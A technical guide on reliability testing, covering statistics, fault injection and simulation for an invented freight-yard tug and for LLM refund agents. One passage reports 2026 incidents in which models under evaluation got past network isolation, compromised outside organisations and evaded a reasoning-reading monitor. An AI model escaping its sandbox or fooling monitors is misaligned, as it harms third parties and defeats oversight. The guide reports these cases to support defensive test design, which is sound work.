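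ε is estimated by running both systems k times, sorting the k distances and taking the one at position (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. This method, conformal prediction, needs no assumption about how the distances are distributed, as long as the runs are independent and come from the same conditions. A test in the driving simulator CARLA compared two learned lane-keeping controllers in a 180-degree left turn. With 700 pairs of runs and δ = 5%, ε was the 666th smallest distance, 1.88. In 300 further pairs, 96% of the distances were at most 1.88, consistent with the guaranteed 95%.

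This is a convincing estimate of how much the controllers differ, but it is not evidence that the second one is safe. The requirement was to stay within 2.25 of the lane's centre. The runs began at random positions up to 1 away from the centre, so 5% of them started with a margin of less than 1.3. The value of c at 95% can therefore be no more than 1.3, and subtracting 1.88 from it gives a negative number.

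Qin and colleagues report the same outcome for a simpler simulated car. Its first controller had a margin of 0.30 and ε was 0.71, so the second controller was guaranteed only a margin of at least −0.41. The second controller's measured margin was 0.11, so it did meet the requirement. A negative bound means that compliance has not been demonstrated, and the tester has to test the second system directly. The tug's braking distance has a margin of less than 0.1 m, so a guarantee would rarely still hold after a change of controller.

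### The number of failure-free runs

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each run. It gets through one run with probability 1 − p, and through n independent runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants this chance to be no greater than α, which is 5% for a confidence of 95%. Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

For a tolerated failure rate of 1% the result is 298.1, so the test needs 299 runs without a failure.

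| Tolerated failure rate | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.5% | 460 | 598 | 919 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

At 95% confidence, the required number of runs, n, is close to 3/p, where p is the tolerated failure rate, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. Raising the confidence takes relatively few extra runs, but lowering the tolerated rate by a factor of ten takes ten times as many runs.

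It is easy to enter the confidence level C by mistake instead of α. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) describes replacing ln(C) with −ln(1 − C) as a convenience, although its worked example correctly uses −ln(1 − C). Using C = 0.95 instead of α = 0.05 would reduce the tug's 299 runs to six.

The formula also shows that a small trial can prove little. If the operators had stopped the tug in time in all 40 events, the trial would have shown, at 95% confidence, only that they are late or absent less than 7.2% of the time. Even that bound is too low, because ten operators handled four events each, so the 40 results are not independent.

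The probability that the tug is good enough depends on what people knew about it before the test as well as on the test results, so a confidence of 95% does not mean a 95% probability. Bloomfield and Rushby note that if a system runs for n hours without a failure and nobody knows anything else about it, it has only about an even chance of running another n hours without one. If design reviews and verification have already made the assessors 95% confident that the system contains no relevant fault, n failure-free hours make it likely that another 10n will follow. Assessors could reach that prior confidence in the tug's brakes and its short laser program. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that they can reach it for components based on machine learning, since nobody can explain why those components should work.

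### Allowing for failures

A test that permits no failures will reject many good systems. A tug that fails in 0.1% of runs is ten times better than a 1% requirement, yet it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 runs. The manufacturer can reduce this risk by agreeing to a longer test that tolerates some failures. To find its length, the tester looks for the smallest n at which a system with failure rate p has no more than a 5% chance of producing r failures or fewer:

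Σ (k = 0 to r) C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ ≤ α

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. For a tolerated rate of 1%, the results are as follows.

| Failures allowed | Runs | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% | If it is 0.5% | If it is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% | 5% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% | 5% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% | 5% |

All three tests are equally strict towards a tug that fails 1% of the time, but the longer ones are more likely to pass a good tug. A manufacturer who expects a true failure rate near 0.5% should improve the tug before paying for any of the tests.

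The tester must choose the row of the table in advance. Suppose the plan was 299 runs without a failure, but one failure occurs and the tester extends the test to 473 runs, for which the table allows one failure. A tug with a true failure rate of 1% then has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. Restarting from zero after every failure is worse, because such a tug is more likely than not to pass at least once in 14 attempts. If the developers repair something between attempts, the modified tug needs a new test, but the report should still list the earlier attempts.

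Other statistical methods can penalise failures more heavily. The conservative Bayesian method in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) starts from what assessors can justify believing before the test and makes the least favourable assumption about the rest. It can require substantially fewer test miles than the usual calculation if no fatal accidents occur, but it requires more if they occur, even at the tolerated rate.

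One failure in 299 runs does not show that the tug is unsafe. The tester can still say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1.6%. Because that limit is above 1%, the verdict is that the tug has not been shown to meet the 1% requirement.

### How often the tug drives on in fog

Fog comes to the invented yard twice per 1,000 hours of operation. The tug drives on if the monitor misses the fog, which may happen in 1% of events, or if the monitor detects it and the fallback then fails, which may happen in 0.5% of the remaining 99%. At these limits the hazard occurs at a rate of

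0.002 per hour × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.005) ≈ 0.00003 per hour

or about 3 times in 100,000 hours. Injuries will be rarer, because somebody also has to be in the way.

The direct way to show this is to drive the tug for long enough without a failure. For a rate of λ per hour, the time needed is −ln(α)/λ. At 95% confidence (α = 0.05), this is about 100,000 hours, or more than 11 years of continuous driving by one tug.

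Fault injection removes most of the waiting. The tester produces fog 299 times and checks whether the monitor sends the stop command in time, then triggers the command 598 times and checks whether the tug reaches Held. At ten minutes a run, the 897 runs take about 19 working days. Each of the two tests has at most a 5% chance of passing a component that fails too often. The chance that at least one test makes this error is therefore at most 10%, so the joint confidence in the hazard rate is at least 90%. For a joint confidence of 95%, the chance of error must be at most 2.5% for each test, which requires 368 and 736 runs. At 90% confidence, the direct method would need about 77,000 hours instead of 100,000.

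Testing the whole chain at once takes even fewer runs. If the tester produces fog around the complete tug and checks only whether it ends up in Held, the tolerated failure rate is about 1.5%, and 199 failure-free runs are enough to show at 95% confidence that the tug meets it. Separate tests are still useful if the fog chamber is too small for the tug, or if other safeguards use the same fallback. On the tug, a lost link and a laser fault both lead to the same stop, so the 598 runs also count towards the requirements for those two faults.

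For cars on public roads, it is impractical to drive enough test miles before sale to demonstrate safety directly. *Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock, estimates that showing reliability in terms of deaths and injuries would take between hundreds of millions and hundreds of billions of miles. *Certified Control* (2021) gives 275 million miles for 95% confidence that driverless cars have a lower death rate than human drivers, and adds that any change to the code invalidates the evidence. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* gives 844 million miles, using a target twice as strict and a further safety factor of two.

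Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, calculated that testing the perception system directly on recorded pictures would require at least 1.5 trillion correctly labelled pictures. Labelling them at the German minimum wage would cost about €1.2 trillion, a third of the country's annual output.

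They then considered whether developers could avoid so many runs, as many hope to, by installing two independent systems and testing each against a much looser limit. If two recognition networks on the tug each independently missed 1 person in 100, demonstrating the joint rate of 1 in 10,000 directly would take 29,956 failure-free runs, while testing the networks separately would take 368 runs of each for the same joint confidence.

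Neural networks tend to make the same mistakes. Gottschalk and colleagues trained networks on simple recognition tasks with different data, designs and starting values, and the errors of even the most diverse networks had a correlation of about 0.60. For two systems with the same failure rate p and a correlation ρ between their failures, the joint failure rate is p² + ρp(1 − p). With p = 1% and ρ = 0.60, both networks would miss the same person about once in 166 encounters, compared with once in 10,000 if their failures were independent. Special training removed the correlation but made the individual networks worse. These were small academic tasks, very different from operation in a freight yard, but the result is reason enough to measure the overlap first.

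### What the calculation assumes

The hazard rate of 3 in 100,000 hours assumes that fog comes twice per 1,000 hours, which has to be checked against the yard's log. Records from only one summer don't give a usable fog rate. If the log shows 20 fog events in 10,000 hours, the true rate could be as high as 2.9 per 1,000 hours at 95% confidence. The hazard rate then rises to 4.3 in 100,000 hours, and the joint confidence falls to at least 85% because any of three estimates could now be wrong.

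The injected runs must also resemble real events and match the proportions in which they occur. Suppose that one in five natural fogs is patchy, but the tester's machine produces only even fog. After 299 clean runs, the miss rate in even fog is below 1%, but the monitor might still miss every patchy fog, and so at least 20% of all fogs. Lohn warns that test data for machine learning often has the same weakness. Test runs are also weaker evidence if the system can detect that it is being tested and behaves differently, a particular concern with software agents.

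Published guarantees often include little detail about such conditions. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) examined 104 papers on computer-controlled physical systems and recorded 423 assumptions behind their results. Assumptions about sensing, perception and neural networks were comparatively rare, even in the fields where they matter most. Many safety claims held only for particular starting conditions. An assessor who reads "safe with 95% confidence" should ask about the positions, speeds and weather at the start of the runs.

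The assumption that testers break most easily is that runs are independent. If they fill a hall with fog 30 times and drive the tug through each filling ten times, they have 300 runs. But if the monitor responds the same way to all ten runs in a filling, those runs count as only 30 independent tests, and 30 clean results show a miss rate below 9.5% rather than below 1%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists other reasons why failures cluster. The situations that make a program fail often lie close together, so a system that enters such a region stays in it for a while. A first failure can also corrupt the program's memory and make the next one more likely, or the surroundings can get steadily worse, as when an aircraft flies into a storm.

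Their analysis shows that if assessors suspect that failures cluster, a long series without any failure can leave them less confident than a series with a few. The likely reason is that an unbroken series of successes might be one long good spell, whereas scattered single failures suggest that the runs are independent. They also found that if assessors begin with too little confidence in the system, favourable results will eventually reduce that confidence further, so testing cannot succeed and the manufacturer should go back to the design.

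The tester can make the tug's runs more independent by mixing their order, varying the place, the fog and the time of day, and restarting the computer before each run. But restarting also clears any errors that build up over hours of driving. To catch those errors, the tester needs a separate series of runs in which the tug has already worked a full shift before the fog arrives.

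## Provoking failures in simulation, on test sites and in service

Most runs in the invented tug's test plan require the tester to cause a failure on purpose. The tester has to decide where and when to introduce each fault, and how to keep the test from hurting anyone.

### Running a fault-injection campaign

A campaign works through the failure table one class at a time:

1. Copy the required reaction and its time limit from the table before the run.
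2. Specify the fault.
3. Run the scenario without the fault, as a reference.
4. Inject the fault, and confirm with a separate instrument that it arrived.
5. Record what the system did and what happened around it.
6. Remove the fault, restore the starting state and check it.
7. Repeat with a different moment, place or severity.

For the second step, *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) requires a location, a type and a time for each fault. Its sensor fault types include a wrong offset, a stuck value, a delay, noise and slow drift. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) also specifies how long the fault lasts, how severe it is and which hazard should follow. A test instruction should therefore be specific enough for another tester to repeat, such as "cover 80% of the lens for 10 s, starting when the tug is 8 m from a parked trailer" rather than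 "cover the camera".

The tester can introduce faults at five levels:

| Level | Example on the invented tug | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Cover the lens, tilt the camera mount or freeze the laser readings | Whether natural dirt and damage have the same effect |
| Model | Change the network's label from "person" to "pallets" | How often the network makes this mistake by itself |
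| Software | Suspend the route planner or overload the computer | Which real defect would cause this |
| Network | Delay messages by 0.36 s or cut the link | Whether real interference comes in other patterns |
| Operator | Freeze his picture, or telephone him during an alarm | How he behaves when he suspects no test |

Changing the network's output label is the easiest way to test the class of plausible misperceptions, which give no sign of error, because the tester does not have to find an image that the network misclassifies. The run shows whether the tug still slows to 5 km/h within 1.5 m of the supposed pallets.

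When a fault is injected can matter as much as which fault it is. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) compares results from a test bench on which a self-driving system lost some of its camera images. With 10% of the images missing, the system still completed 94% of runs in which it followed another vehicle, but only 55% of runs in which it overtook one. A tester who blocks the tug's camera only on a straight, empty aisle would similarly overestimate how well the tug copes with the fault.

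The reference run shows what happens without the fault. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (extended version)* (2026) corrupted a driving model's stored numbers in 400 simulated drives. One of the two hazards also occurred in 1% of fault-free drives, so without the reference run, a tester would blame the injected faults for every occurrence of that hazard.

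*InjectV* (2026), a tool that simulates attacks on processors, compares each run with a fault-free one and sorts the outcomes into categories that include time-outs, crashes, "no effect" and "unknown". It flags the unknown cases for further analysis. A "no effect" result also needs careful interpretation, because the tug may have tolerated the fault, or the fault may never have reached it, for example because the tester covered the lens after the tug had already switched to its laser.

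InjectV can start every run from the same stored state, but the tug's tester has to clean the lens, restart the computer and let the brakes cool between runs, or each run will affect the results of the next.

### Choosing scenarios and combining faults

The EU's 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles, which Régnier and colleagues summarize, set separate performance requirements for nominal traffic, critical traffic, failures and the edges of the operating domain. For the tug, nominal traffic could be an ordinary trip with a trailer, critical traffic a driver stepping out, a failure a blinded camera, and the edge of the domain dusk. The rules also require a test that the vehicle does not brake hard for an object it can safely drive over. The yard's plastic bags belong in the tug's test plan to check for the same unnecessary braking.

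Tests also need to combine faults. The tug's eight failure classes form 28 pairs, or 56 if the order counts. Yuan and Kurdahi allow 12 minutes for each run on their bench, including setup, so one run of each ordered pair would take about 11 hours. Testing each pair with five different intervals between the two faults would raise this to 56 hours. Adding a third fault to every combination soon becomes impractical, so testing again starts with faults that may share a cause, such as fog and a damp antenna connector.

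### Searching for failing cases

A search program can find failures that nobody thought to stage. For the tug, it might vary the speed, the distance at which a person steps out and how fast the person walks. It starts with 20 random combinations, simulates them and scores each by how close the tug came to the person. It keeps the combinations with the closest approaches, mixes and slightly changes their values, and simulates the new set. After many rounds, most of the scenarios are dangerous.

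Searching for failures in a detailed simulator is slow, while a simplified one can miss failures that depend on realistic sensors or physics. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) combined the two. The researchers first ran 592 scenarios in both kinds of simulator and trained a classifier to predict when the verdicts would match. The search then used the fast simulator where the classifier predicted a match and the detailed one otherwise. They compared this method with using either simulator alone, and with a "surrogate" model that predicts the score and skips the simulation when the prediction seems safe.

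The study covered two self-driving systems and three scenarios, with six searches for each method in each scenario. Each search lasted 2.5 to 6 hours, and the study used more than 27,000 simulations in total. For each method, the table gives the average number of failures per search that the detailed simulator confirmed, then the share of the known groups of similar failures that the method found.

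| Method | Pedestrian crossing | Car cutting in | Motorway lane change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast simulator only | 17 / 23% | 0 / 0% | 6 / 22% |
| Detailed simulator only | 76 / 60% | 129 / 83% | 16 / 77% |
| Surrogate model | 164 / 11% | 88 / 17% | 37 / 55% |
| SimFusion | 247 / 94% | 177 / 100% | 44 / 88% |

On average, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone. It found only 17% to 22% more than a version that chose the simulator at random, so most of the gain probably came from mixing the simulators rather than from the classifier, which Sorokin and colleagues credit. A manufacturer can mix simulators without training a classifier.

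The number of failures found is a poor measure of a search. In the pedestrian scenario, the surrogate method found more than twice as many failures as the detailed simulator alone, but they were mostly similar and covered only 11% of the groups, compared with 60% for the simulator alone. *Dynasto* (2026) grouped about 200 distinct failures of each system it tested into about 12 patterns. A developer needs these patterns because one repair may remove all the failures in a pattern.

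Reported failures also need checking. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) took 1,000 runs from an existing search tool, which had flagged 169 of them. A manual audit found 13 whose failure labels differed from the tool's records and marked another 19 as uncertain.

Guided search sometimes finds little more than random sampling does. In Dynasto, it found slightly more patterns, but the difference was not statistically significant. In *SafePlanner* (2026), however, random inputs found only four bugs, while the full method found ten. A random series is easy enough to run first, and it also gives a failure rate if its scenarios match the mix in the yard.

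### What each setting can establish

| Setting | What it can establish for the invented tug | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Reactions to thousands of combinations, including some too dangerous to stage | That the real brakes, sensors and ground behave as modelled |
| Hardware in the loop (the real computer in simulated surroundings) | Timing, overload and the effects of computer faults | That the simulated surroundings are realistic |
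| Test track | Real stopping distances and reactions to staged faults | How often such situations occur, or how unsuspecting people behave |
| Shadow operation | False alarms and disagreements in ordinary yard traffic | What would have happened if the software had been driving |
| Live trial | How the tug, its operator and the lorry drivers work together | That rare failures are rare enough |

In shadow operation, the software receives live sensor data but controls nothing, for instance while a person drives the tug. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a report for the US Air Force, notes that some automated-vehicle systems selectively record data when the AI and the driver disagree. This keeps the amount of data manageable but misses cases where both make the same mistake. The driver's decisions also determine what the cameras record next, so shadow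 operation cannot show how the software would recover from a situation it had created.

Shadow operation is well suited to measuring false alarms. The fog monitor may raise one false alarm every 50 hours, so a few hundred hours of ordinary work would give a first estimate of the rate without injected faults.

Live trials are the most realistic setting, but Régnier and colleagues warn that these trials may endanger the public and that testers can control and repeat them only to a limited extent. The same EU approval rules do not accept simulation as the only evidence. The approval authority must also conduct or witness physical tests.

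Manufacturers need to return to simulation and test sites after trials in service begin. The US Air Force traditionally finished developmental testing before starting operational testing with representative users. The National Academies conclude that this separation does not work for AI, because developers have to retrain it as conditions change. If something unexpected happens during a live trial of the tug, the manufacturer should add it to the simulation as a new scenario, then test the repaired software on the track before returning it to the yard.

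### Assessing the simulator

The EU's approval rules judge a simulator by five properties. The manufacturer writes the assessment and the approval authority examines it. Applied to the invented tug, the questions could be:

- Capability: can the simulator represent fog at all, and what are the risks of relying on it?
- Accuracy: does the simulated tug stop where the real one does?
- Correctness: are the data and algorithms sound?
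- Usability: do the people running it have the training and experience they need?
- Fitness for purpose: does it suit this yard and this assessment?

Accuracy is the easiest to measure, because the tester can run the same scenario on the track and in the simulator. Even a small error can change the test result. For example, the tug is required to stop within 6.5 m. If the simulated tug brakes at 2 m/s² but the real one brakes at 1.9 m/s², the simulated tug stops in 6.4 m and passes, while the real one takes 6.7 m and fails.

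An overall agreement rate can hide this kind of error. The two simulators in the SimFusion study gave the same result in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other, but in almost all of these scenarios neither simulator reported a failure. Both reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios, so when at least one reported a failure, both did less than one time in ten. A manufacturer should therefore compare simulator and track on runs that fail or nearly fail.

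The direction of the disagreement also matters, because false failures waste time while missed ones leave the system dangerous. The study's text states that the fast simulators mostly missed failures, but its precision and recall figures imply that false failures were more common. Missed failures were a problem either way. In a spot check of scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator, 16% to 20% failed in the detailed one, depending on the system.

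Sorokin and colleagues also treated the detailed simulator's results as ground truth and did not rerun the failed tests on a real vehicle. Régnier and colleagues point out that no validation can prove a simulation valid in every possible scenario. The tester should repeat the most serious simulated failures on the track, along with some of the tests that the system only narrowly passed.

### A complete test record

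In this invented example, the tug loses its radio link just after driving into fog. The record has to contain enough detail for another tester to repeat the run and reach the same verdict.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | 42, lost link with fog, fog first |
| Requirements | (a) After link loss at 15 km/h, stop within 6.5 m without a command. (b) Send a fog stop command within 2 s of visibility falling below 20 m. (c) Leave Held only on an authorised release, once the cause is gone. |
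| System | Tug 3, software version 3.2.1, loaded trailer |
| Conditions | Fog hall, dry level asphalt, even artificial fog with 12 m visibility |
| Starting state | Normal mode, 15.0 km/h, no faults in the log |
| Reference run | Run 41, same route without fog or link loss: no reaction, as expected |
| Faults | Visibility falls below 20 m at 0.00 s. The tester switches off the tug's transmitter at 0.30 s, for 120 s. |
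| Arrival of the faults | A separate visibility meter read 12 m. A separate receiver picked up no messages after 0.30 s. |
| Stop | Brakes on at 0.76 s; fog stop command at 1.40 s; standstill at 2.84 s, 6.3 m after the link loss; Held at 3.1 s |
| After the stop | Link back at 120.3 s. At 150 s, with visibility still 12 m, the tester sent a release. The tug accepted it and drove 1.9 m before the fog monitor stopped it again. |
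| Surroundings | Lane empty, load had not shifted |
| Performance | (a) pass, (b) pass, (c) fail |
| Safe state | Kept after the first stop until 150 s, then lost |
| Restoration | Transmitter on, fog cleared, computer restarted, self-check passed |
| Evidence | Tug log, meter and receiver data, two videos, names of the tester and a witness |
| Follow-up | The software had stored only the lost link as the cause. Repair it and repeat both orders of this pair. |

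The tug was already braking for the lost link when the fog command arrived, so its software did not store fog as a second cause for braking. When the link returned, the software treated the cause as gone. The tug would have passed a test of either fault alone, and it would have passed this test too if the tester had ended it when the tug stopped.

### Keeping the test from doing harm

Run 42 removes the operator's stop command, and the crew cannot see the tug in the fog. The site therefore needs protection that works without the stop command or a view of the tug. A light barrier 10 m beyond the point of link loss could trigger a separate device that cuts the drive and applies the second brake. If the device takes 0.1 s to react and the second brake is as strong as the first, the tug stops after 14.8 m. The crew might keep 20 m clear and put a soft barrier at the end in case the second brake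 also fails.

Testers of software agents also switch off safeguards to find out what the underlying model can do. The main protection for everyone outside the test environment is then its isolation. In 2026, several AI companies disclosed that this isolation had failed or had never existed.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models in the company's internal cybersecurity evaluations had no direct internet access but circumvented the controls meant to keep them offline. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for open-source models and datasets.

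Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during testing. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, an outside evaluator, had left them connected. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed the intrusions, and nor had the two affected organisations that Anthropic was initially able to reach. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular.

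Irregular, the evaluator, explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that a company name it had invented for an exercise matched a real internet domain, a match its initial check had missed. It attributes the incidents to poor control of internet access but argues that realistic tests sometimes need such access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a model also took unauthorised actions in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, where the testers had deliberately granted internet access. Testers who grant access therefore still need to limit which systems the agent may touch.

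The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal OpenAI team saw models reaching the internet in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. A rule that any unexpected outside connection ends the run would have taken the decision about stopping away from the staff on call.

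The models' share of the blame is less clear. Anthropic at first called its incidents closer to an operational failure, because the models' written reasoning treated real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic later withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed, and found biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the misconfiguration. One type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the most worrying incident, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. A test site should therefore base its stop rules on what the agent does, such as the connections it opens.

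The following checks draw on these reports and apply equally to the invented tug:

| Before the run | Software agent | Invented tug |
|---|---|---|
| Test the barrier itself | From inside the environment, try every route to an outside machine that the site owns; all must fail | Trip the light barrier at walking pace and confirm that the second brake comes on |
| Agree on the setup in writing | Developer and test site list the connections, disabled safeguards and permitted targets | Manufacturer and test site list the disabled functions and the closed area |
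| Check what else the test could reach | Compare invented names and addresses with real ones | Confirm that the transmitter serves no other tug |
| Monitor independently | Watch outgoing traffic live, on equipment that the agent cannot change | Track the tug with sensors outside it |
| Fix the stop rule | Any connection outside the permitted list ends the run | Any person in the lane, or any movement past the mark, ends the run |
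| Prepare for harm | Keep complete logs and a list of people to notify | Have first aid and the local key switch ready |

The site needs to repeat these checks before every run. Irregular notes that new websites appear constantly, so a name that was fictional when an engineer chose it may belong to somebody a month later.

Logs help only if reviewers search the right ones. Anthropic's first review covered about 141,000 runs in which it believed that models could have reached the internet. The review missed a set of runs that also had access, and with them a fourth incident from January, which the company found in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity. Choosing logs by the network's actual configuration would be safer than relying on what people believe about it.

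A long record of harmless runs is weak evidence that the isolation works. According to Irregular, the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a site would have a 97% chance of seeing no incident in 299 runs. Testing the routes to the outside directly takes minutes and can reveal an open connection before the first run.

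## Testing software agents built on language models

The hypothetical tug brakes and stands still when it loses its radio link, but a software agent has no equivalent resting position. If the agent is switched off, a payment it has already ordered will still go out, and a file it was rewriting will be left half finished. Whether the agent has reached a safe state depends on the condition of the systems it was working on, so the tester has to inspect those as well.

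In a second invented example, an online shop uses an agent to refund customers for returned goods. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, issues the refund through a payment service, records it in the shop's books and e-mails the customer. It is allowed to refund up to €100 per return and €2,000 a day.

### A crash between paying and recording

Suppose a refund agent's computer crashes after the payment service has paid a customer €80 but before the agent has recorded the payment. After the restart, the agent's records show no refund. If the agent pays again, the customer receives €160. If it assumes the payment went through, it is right in this case, but the same assumption would leave the customer with nothing if the crash had happened before the payment. If it halts, nobody knows whether the customer was paid.

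Engineers combine three measures against this:

1. Before paying, the program that runs the model stores a record of the intended refund.
2. The program gives the refund a fixed identifier, and the payment service never carries out the same identifier twice. This makes the request idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect.
3. After a crash, the program asks the payment service about every refund without a recorded outcome. This step is called reconciliation.

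The identifier should come from the return number rather than from the text the model writes. After a restart, the model might write €79.90 instead of €80, and an identifier computed from that text would make the request count as a new refund.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested these measures by interrupting an agent's actions with ten classes of fault. In 200 trials, the program either crashed just after an action or received the same request twice. Three simpler versions of the program each repeated the action in 117 of these trials, and the full version never did. Xu then switched off reconciliation but kept the identifiers. The program still repeated no actions, so a test that counted only repeats would have passed it, but it could not establish the action's outcome after any of 100 crashes.

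Some actions have built-in protection against repetition. In a later series with lost or delayed responses, the simpler versions repeated 66 of 100 actions, but they never repeated the action that moved a case from one stated status to another, because the case no longer had the starting status given in the second request. The payment service could similarly accept a refund only for an order marked "paid".

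The full version handled about one-seventh as many operations per second as the simplest one. On the slower of two machines, it still handled three a second, more than most shops need. A more serious problem was that when Xu made the program fail while saving its evidence, it left 75 of 100 actions unfinished, because it did not close an action without a record.

Xu's preprint has not been peer reviewed, and its trials reuse a small number of cases. In the later series, the full version did not repeat an action in any of 100 trials, which would put the failure rate below 3% at 95% confidence if the trials were independent. But the trials came from only 12 cases, and 12 tests without a failure only put the rate below 22%.

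For the refund agent, the tester stops the program at each of these points and restarts it:

| Point of interruption | Required result after the restart |
|---|---|
| Before the program stores the intended refund | One payment |
| After storing it, before the payment | One payment |
| After the payment, before the entry in the books | No second payment; the books show €80 |
| The same, with the payment service unreachable | No payment; the refund goes on a list for staff |
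| After the entry in the books, before the e-mail | No second payment; one e-mail |

The tester should also find out how long the payment service keeps identifiers. If it deletes them after a day, a computer that stays off over a weekend may repeat a payment on Monday.

### The same task with different results

An agent may fail a task that it has completed before. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each of 165 general research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks, in which the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. They turned off the models' deliberate randomness where providers allowed it, but agents still often failed some runs of a task they solved in others. Over two years of model releases, accuracy improved much more than reliability.

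One measure of an agent's consistency on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. Five successes in five runs give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the agent is perfectly consistent, so testers also need the success rate. Even an agent with a high success rate can be likely to fail at least once over repeated runs. If a refund agent handles a return correctly 90% of the time and the runs are independent, it has only a 59% chance of handling it correctly five times in a row.

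Rewording a request without changing its meaning also changed the results, much more for some models than for others. In the customer-service tasks, the most common violation across all models was a wrong charge or refund. The newest models broke the rules markedly less often, according to the language model that judged the runs.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum acceptable results before the test runs and reporting each measure separately. The measures include how many prohibited actions the agent attempted, how many of those the safeguards blocked, how often the agent recovered from errors and how long it took to reach a safe state. Separate reporting matters because an average can hide a rare but serious failure. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score for the same reason. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that an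 agent can be consistent under ideal conditions but fail easily when conditions vary, so some test runs should combine a reworded request with a tool failure.

### When the tools fail

Studies of how agents cope with failing tools seem to contradict one another. When Rabanser and colleagues injected API, login and tool-calling errors with a probability of 20%, most models did almost as well as without them. But in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) found that faults cut the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. They tested two sizes of one open model in three agent frameworks over 1,350 runs, with tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools.

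Whether retrying helps an agent depends on how long the fault lasts. If each attempt fails independently with a probability of 20%, three attempts will all fail less than 1% of the time, so an agent that retries will usually succeed. In tests by Iannillo and colleagues, 91% of the injected faults were permanent, so retrying did not help with them. They took their mix of faults from problem reports about MCP tools and describe it as a stress test, because people are more likely to report lasting faults than brief ones.

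The kind of fault mattered even more in *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026). The study ran nine models on 400 tasks with simulated tools, first without faults and then with four kinds of fault. A model could succeed by trying again, switching to another tool or, if there was no other tool, giving up properly. The table shows how often two of the models succeeded. The warning told them that tools might fail and suggested ways to recover.

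| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | With a warning | Gemini 3.1 Pro | With a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | – | 71% | – |
| One error message | 49% | 76% | 60% | 65% |
| Permanent error message | 27% | 40% | 30% | 43% |
| Plausible wrong data, once | 6% | 28% | 7% | 43% |
| Plausible wrong data, permanently | 6% | 25% | 9% | 34% |

Plausible wrong data did the most damage because it gave the models no error to react to. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) found the same pattern with 12 types of fault. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77, and the agents usually failed by confidently using wrong data rather than by crashing. A "task finished" signal does not show that the work was done well. In the study by Iannillo and colleagues, agents under faults still finished 88% to 97% of their tasks, depending on the model and framework, although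 the quality of their work fell sharply.

A test plan that contains only timeouts and error messages will therefore make an agent look much safer than it is. For the refund agent, the tester could make the order database return a price of €95 for an item that cost €59. The response looks normal, and the amount is within the €100 limit. The model will probably accept the wrong price, so an ordinary program should compare every refund with the original charge at the payment service before any money moves.

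Mazumder and Lia's software lets a developer replay the same fault with a new safeguard switched on to check whether it works. Because agents vary between runs, one successful replay is not enough.

### Degraded modes for an agent

An agent can fall back in at least five ways. In the invented shop, they could look like this:

| Mode | Example of a trigger | Test and required result |
|---|---|---|
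| Ask before acting | Staff have corrected two refunds in one day | A clerk approves €40, and the tester changes the amount to €90 before payment. The program must ask again. |
| Read-only | The books and the payment service disagree | The tester orders a refund through every available tool. The payment service must reject each request. |
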